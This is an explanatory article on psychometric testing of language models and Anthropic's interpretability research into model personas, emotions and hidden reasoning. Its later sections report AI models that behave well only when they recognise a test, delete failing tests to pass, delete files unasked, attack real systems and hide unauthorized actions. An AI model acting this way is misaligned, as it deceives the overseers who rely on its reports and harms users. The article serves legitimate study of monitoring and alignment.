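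Jung and colleagues then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. The scores had either weak positive correlations with this behaviour or negative ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low for sexism but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth. Each trait had only one practical task, so another task might have matched the scores better. Still, the models with the lowest sexism and racism scores tended to do worse on these tasks.

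One explanation is that the questions are too obvious. The sexism test includes the claim that "women seek to gain power by getting control over men", and chat models have had plenty of training in how to respond to that. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found evidence for this explanation in eight open models. Two questionnaires about values ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74. The researchers then took everyday requests for advice or opinions, each with several possible replies that human raters had linked to particular values. They ranked the model's values again, using the probability it assigned to each reply, and this ranking had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those from the questionnaires. When they reworded the questionnaires to hide what each item was about,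 the models' answers became less consistent.

Song and colleagues used prewritten replies, so they did not measure what the models would have said unprompted. Their comparison with people is still useful because people's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with. The questionnaires and the replies therefore have something in common, at least for humans.

One remedy is to write a questionnaire for models, like the "species-specific" tests that Feuillade-Montixi and Kees wanted. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, did this with 300 questions about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers fell into five stable traits that did not match the Big Five. Contreras also collected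 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same traits.

The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09. It was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, though with 25 models even that figure is uncertain. For caution it was slightly negative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The raters agreed well about which models were cautious, so unsuitable human concepts can't be the whole problem. Contreras suspects that training shapes how a model describes itself without making the description match its behavior.

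The most favourable result comes from asking narrower questions. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that broad traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, with correlations rarely above 0.2. They asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific task, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a game, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. Across three tasks, on risk, honesty and flattery, intentions and actions had an average correlation of 0.40, about as high as in people, while the Big Five predicted nothing. This average excludes a fourth task, on implicit bias, where models that reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this because people sometimes show the same reversal.

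Much of the agreement disappeared when the questions and the task came in separate conversations. The correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty and from 0.47 to roughly zero for flattery, and only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link overall. In the flattery task, a model's earlier answers seem to have influenced its behaviour simply by being in the conversation. A company can't rely on that effect to predict how a model will treat its customers, who won't have given the model a questionnaire first.

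### The reply

Defenders of psychometrics have responded partly by claiming less. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports on nine models that answered seven questionnaires five times each in Chinese and in English. It tests whether the questionnaires produce repeatable patterns that distinguish one model from another, but does not claim that models have human-like personalities. This avoids the charge of treating a chatbot as a person. But Contreras's questionnaire also produced repeatable patterns, and they were a poor guide to behaviour, so a "behavioural signature" may show only how a model fills in questionnaires.

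Hagendorff and colleagues are in a stronger position, because they had already recommended experiments over self-report. Binz and Schulz's finding about slot machines came from observing GPT-3's choices, so the failure of personality scores does not count against it. Hagendorff and colleagues also defend psychological vocabulary in general, arguing that psychologists explained people in terms of beliefs and intentions without knowing which neurons were involved, and that such terms can likewise help explain a model even if nothing inside it corresponds to them exactly. This is reasonable as long as the terms lead to correct predictions, which they often failed to do in the questionnaire studies.

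### Models as stand-ins for people

Some psychologists run experiments on language models to learn about people. A model can answer a survey thousands of times in an afternoon for little money, and a researcher can tell it to answer as a retired farmer or a student. *The Mind in the Machine* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) divides earlier surveys of the literature by whether they cover models as tools for psychology, models as subjects of psychological analysis, or psychological ideas as a way to improve models. Machine psychology studies models as subjects. Researchers who use models in place of human volunteers are treating them as tools, and Hagendorff described this use in 2023 as machine psychology in reverse.

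GPT-3's success at Wason's card task was an interesting finding about GPT-3, but it also makes the model a poor stand-in for the many human volunteers who fail the task. Hagendorff and colleagues report that human-like biases had largely disappeared from newer models by 2024. If so, models may become worse stand-ins as they improve, unless researchers train or prompt them to make human mistakes.

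Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, describes two attitudes to such simulations. "Trustful" researchers are satisfied if the answers match human data closely enough. "Distrustful" ones also want evidence that the model reaches its answers in something like the way a person does, which is hard to get while its internal processing is poorly understood. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that the standard of proof depends on the claim, and that it is highest for studies that treat a model as a theory of how human thinking works, which need more evidence than human-like answers alone.

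Song and colleagues found that when they told models to take on a demographic identity, the models' questionnaire scores shifted much as scores differ between real groups of people, but their preferences among replies to everyday requests did not shift in this way. A simulated survey could therefore look realistic even if the same simulated people would be useless in a study of how people give advice.

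The two kinds of research are easy to confuse because they share methods and sometimes criteria. In *AI Psychometrics* (2026), for example, one sign that a test is valid for language models is that their answers lead to the same psychological model as human answers do. That would matter a great deal to someone looking for a stand-in, but it would not show that the scores predict the language model's own behavior. Binz has done both kinds of research. In 2025 he and a large group of colleagues published Centaur, a language model they trained on data from human psychology experiments to predict people's choices. Jung and colleagues then included Centaur among their 17 models and gave it the tests for sexism and racism, as a subject in its own right.

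## 'AI psychiatry' and 'model psych' at Anthropic

The researchers in these studies mostly had to judge a model by what it wrote, but a company can also record what happens inside its own models while they write. On 24 July 2025 (possibly still the 23rd in California), Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic was launching an "AI psychiatry" team as part of its interpretability work. Lindsey had come to the company from a doctorate in computational neuroscience. The team would study personas, motivations and situational awareness (a model's ability to tell what it is and what situation it is in), and how these lead to "spooky/unhinged behaviors". The announcement was mainly a call for applicants, and Lindsey didn't explain in it why he had chosen "psychiatry" over "psychology". The word does suit a team that is interested in disturbing behaviour and can intervene inside the model as well as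 talk to it.

By April 2026 Lindsey was less definite. He now led what he called the "model psych" team, and when his father interviewed him for the podcast episode *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), he said the name stood for "psychology or psychiatry or psychic. No one really knows what it means". If interpretability is like neuroscience, he said, his team does something like cognitive neuroscience, or works on its border with psychology. According to his profile for MATS, the training programme that Feuillade-Montixi attended, the team also audits Anthropic's production models by monitoring their internal activity for signs of deception, manipulation or awareness of being evaluated.

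One of these audits found that an earlier Claude model behaved well in tests partly because it recognized them, which an outside observer could easily have missed. The researchers found activity in the model that meant roughly "this looks like a test", and when they suppressed it, the model misbehaved more often.

Other people at Anthropic used the vocabulary too. A 2025 Anthropic advertisement for a job in model welfare, the study of whether models have interests that deserve moral concern, lists "LLM psychology and behavior" as a research area.

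### Persona vectors

About a week after the psychiatry team launched, Anthropic published a method for finding and changing character traits inside a model. Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi led the work, Lindsey supervised it, and Owain Evans was a collaborator. The method relies on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model produces as it processes text.

Suppose the trait is flattery. A researcher describes it in a sentence or two. A language model then writes a set of questions and two kinds of instructions, one telling the model under study to flatter the user and the other telling it not to. The model answers the questions under both, and another model grades the answers for flattery. The researchers discard any answer that doesn't match its instructions. For each of the others, they take the activations at one layer and average them over the whole answer. They then subtract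 one group's average from the other's:

v = (1/|A|) Σ h(a) − (1/|B|) Σ h(b)

Here A is the set of flattering answers, B is the set of answers without flattery, and h(a) is the averaged list of activations for answer a. The result, v, is the persona vector. If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for the flattering answers and (1, 1) for the others, v would be (2, 0). The two sets would then differ, on average, only in the first number. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, and the difference is usually spread over many of them.

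Researchers can monitor a model by measuring how far its current activations point in the direction of the vector v. Chen and colleagues tested this on two open models with seven and eight billion parameters, for the traits of evil, flattery and making things up. They took the measurement just before the model began to answer, and it correlated with how strongly the answer showed the trait, at 0.75 to 0.83. Much of this correlation came from differences between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it, which are easier to detect than a subtle change.

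Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes makes it show more of the trait, and subtracting v makes it show less. Steering the model this way shows that the vector affects what the model does. This is the main advantage over a personality questionnaire, whose scores may have no connection with behaviour, as several of the academic studies found.

The researchers also used the vectors during training. If a model trains on examples that would make it more malicious, they can add the "evil" vector to its activations throughout training and remove it afterwards. Anthropic compared this to a vaccine. Because the vector already supplies the malice needed to fit the examples, training builds less of it into the model. Developers can also measure examples against the vectors before training and remove those that point too far toward a bad trait. Some of the data this method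 flagged had looked harmless to the researchers.

The trait names still call for some caution. The vector for "evil" depends on how someone described evil and on how another model graded the answers. It also breaks down into narrower components, including insults, conspiracy theories and psychological manipulation, so it may be closer to a collection of bad behaviors than to a single trait.

### The persona selection model

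Persona vectors show that training can shift a model's character, but they don't explain why a narrow set of examples should shift it so broadly. In *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah offered an explanation in which a base model learns to simulate many characters and further training refines one of them, the assistant. They did not claim the idea was original, and credited janus's "Simulators" among other sources.

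Marks and colleagues explain when human terms are appropriate. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A base model continues the story by having David write a lukewarm reference, which requires it to represent what both characters want. Marks and colleagues consider it sensible to talk about David's goals but "fraught" to attribute goals to the network that generates the story. They treat the assistant as a character, like David, so they feel free to discuss its beliefs, preferences and intentions.

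Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training. For each training example, a developer should ask what sort of character would give this answer to this input, because the assistant will become more like that character. This explains why training on flawed code has much less effect when the user has asked for the flaws. They compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting. They also use this reasoning to decide how an assistant should keep its instructions confidential. They prefer to train it to say that it can't reveal them, because training it to say that it doesn't know them would reward a lie and might make it more willing to lie about other things.

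Some of the support comes from studies of models' internals. OpenAI's researchers found that the internal feature that most strongly controlled emergent misalignment also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Another study found a direction in the activations that distinguishes the assistant from other characters. The same direction already existed in the corresponding base models, where it seemed to represent helpful human characters. Marks and colleagues point out a possible bias in this evidence: features learned from human text may be easier for people to interpret than features developed later, so researchers may be finding mainly the ones that fit the theory.

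The theory also allows for mistakes that come from the predictor, like the wrong sum in the Python session. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry".

Marks and colleagues are much less sure whether the assistant is the only source of goals in the system. On one view, the network is like an operating system. It has no goals of its own, and any it seems to pursue come from the characters it runs. On the opposite view, the network is an alien creature with its own goals that wears the assistant as a mask, usually drawn as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. If the second view is right, someone could understand the assistant perfectly and still fail to predict what the system will do.

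One of their experiments is hard to explain under the strictest version of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. For heads, the assistant would calculate the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and for tails, it would write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants of the test, Claude consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

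Since the user was speaking, the assistant's preferences should not have affected the coin. Training may have given the network a preference of its own, or the habit of writing as the assistant may have spread to someone else's text. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle the matter. They also expect that much more training after the base-model stage could make their theory less accurate, though they hadn't noticed this during 2025, when companies increased that training substantially.

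### Emotion concepts

The team's research on emotions, published in April 2026, illustrates how a human concept can help explain what the assistant does. When Claude repeatedly fails at a difficult programming task, it sometimes cheats, for example by deleting a test that its program can't pass. Lindsey said on the podcast that activity representing desperation rises with each failure. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model stopped cheating and admitted that it couldn't do the task. When they increased it, the model cheated more.

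Sometimes the desperation is obvious because Claude complains in capital letters. In other cases the text looks calm, and the desperation shows only in the activations. Surprisingly, activity representing positive emotions increased before early versions of Claude Mythos Preview did something destructive that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting files. Suppressing this activity made the model more likely to stop and consider whether the action was a good idea.

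Lindsey's explanation follows the persona selection model. An angry person writes differently from a happy one, so a model that predicts human text needs to represent emotions, and it uses the same representations when it writes Claude's responses. This doesn't require the model to feel anything. Anthropic has used activity representing guilt or shame to find problems during training, because this activity sometimes appears after the model has done something wrong. Lindsey opposed increasing it to deter bad behaviour. He said that shaming people also works but has strange side effects, and he feared similar ones in a character modelled on people.

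### A psychiatrist's interviews with Claude

In the same month, Anthropic also used psychiatry in its ordinary, clinical sense. It published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Ars Technica reported in *AI on the couch* (2026) that Anthropic had given the model about 20 hours of psychiatry. An outside psychiatrist interviewed the model using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for the emotional conflicts and unconscious patterns behind what a patient says.

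According to the system card, the psychiatrist found that the model had a relatively healthy personality and good impulse control, and that it clearly distinguished external reality from its own mental processes. The main concerns were aloneness and discontinuity, uncertainty about identity, and a felt pressure to perform and earn its worth. The psychiatrist reached these conclusions through conversation, so the method is closer to the LLM whisperers' than to persona vectors.

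A model interviewed in this way may produce a patient's worries because it continues text plausibly and has been put in a patient's position. The interview would then reveal what the model has learned about therapy, and perhaps little about how the assistant behaves elsewhere.

Afshin Khadangi and colleagues had provided some evidence on this a few months earlier in *When AI Takes the Couch* (December 2025). They treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients for up to four weeks. They first asked the models open questions about their early life and fears, as a therapist might, and then gave them standard psychiatric questionnaires. Grok and Gemini described their initial training as a chaotic childhood and their later training as the work of strict parents. All three models reached the human clinical cut-offs for several disorders, and Gemini showed the most severe symptoms.

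The scores depended heavily on how the researchers presented the questions. When ChatGPT and Grok received a whole questionnaire at once, they often recognized it and gave answers that showed few symptoms. Their answers showed much worse symptoms when the questions came one at a time. This dependence would be a serious problem in a clinical test of people, and it suggests that a high score reflects the procedure as much as the model.

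Khadangi and colleagues think their findings go beyond role-play because the models told coherent stories about themselves across many questions, and the stories differed from one model to another. The researchers argue that the models have internalized descriptions of themselves as distressed and constrained, though they don't claim that the models actually suffer. But a model that is good at playing a client would also tell a coherent story. A better test would be to ask the same questions with the model in another role, such as a healthy person at a routine check-up, and see which parts of the story remain.

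The researchers also tried Claude, which refused to play the client and turned the conversation to their wellbeing. A therapist's questions therefore don't inevitably produce the symptoms, and a company's training can make a large difference. The effect of training also makes the favourable report on Claude Mythos Preview harder to interpret. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to have a stable character, and Marks and colleagues mention comfort with lacking persistent memory among the traits Anthropic might want an assistant to have. A psychiatrist who finds a fairly healthy personality that talks about discontinuity may partly be finding the results of that training.

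That can still be useful. If the persona selection model is right, the assistant's character affects how it behaves, and an insecure or resentful character could be dangerous whether or not the model has feelings. The interview is a reasonable way to look for such a character. To show that the model's worries affect more than what it says in therapy, someone would have to find that the same worries influence its behavior in other tasks, as Lindsey's team did with desperation.

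### Reading what a model doesn't write

By the end of 2026, the team was putting more effort into detecting thoughts that a model leaves out of its text. One of its tools, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), translates activations into ordinary language. It consists of two copies of a model trained together. The first describes a list of activations in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the list from that description alone. Both copies receive a greater reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

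The two copies can reconstruct the activations well only if the description contains information about them, and the descriptions became more informative as training went on. But training never directly rewards a faithful or even readable explanation, so the descriptions could in principle include plausible but false details that don't harm the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples by other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model had recognized that it was being evaluated without saying so.

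In another 2026 study, the interpretability team described what Anthropic calls a "mental workspace" in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. The idea comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many parts of the brain at once.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how the whole interpretability team's aims changed over the previous year. The team had concentrated on a complete account of how neural networks work, by dividing them into understandable parts and showing how the parts interact, but this proved difficult. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in writing, and to find out why models misbehave. It also continues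 more basic research on how models think and how training in one situation affects their behaviour in others.

Lindsey gave several reasons for the change. One is that black-box monitoring, including reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, may become less effective as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that models have already caused incidents that need investigating. Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, which a transcript may not show.

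Tools that translate activations into text have made more progress than the attempt at a complete explanation, and Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring of deployed models on them. Lindsey does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
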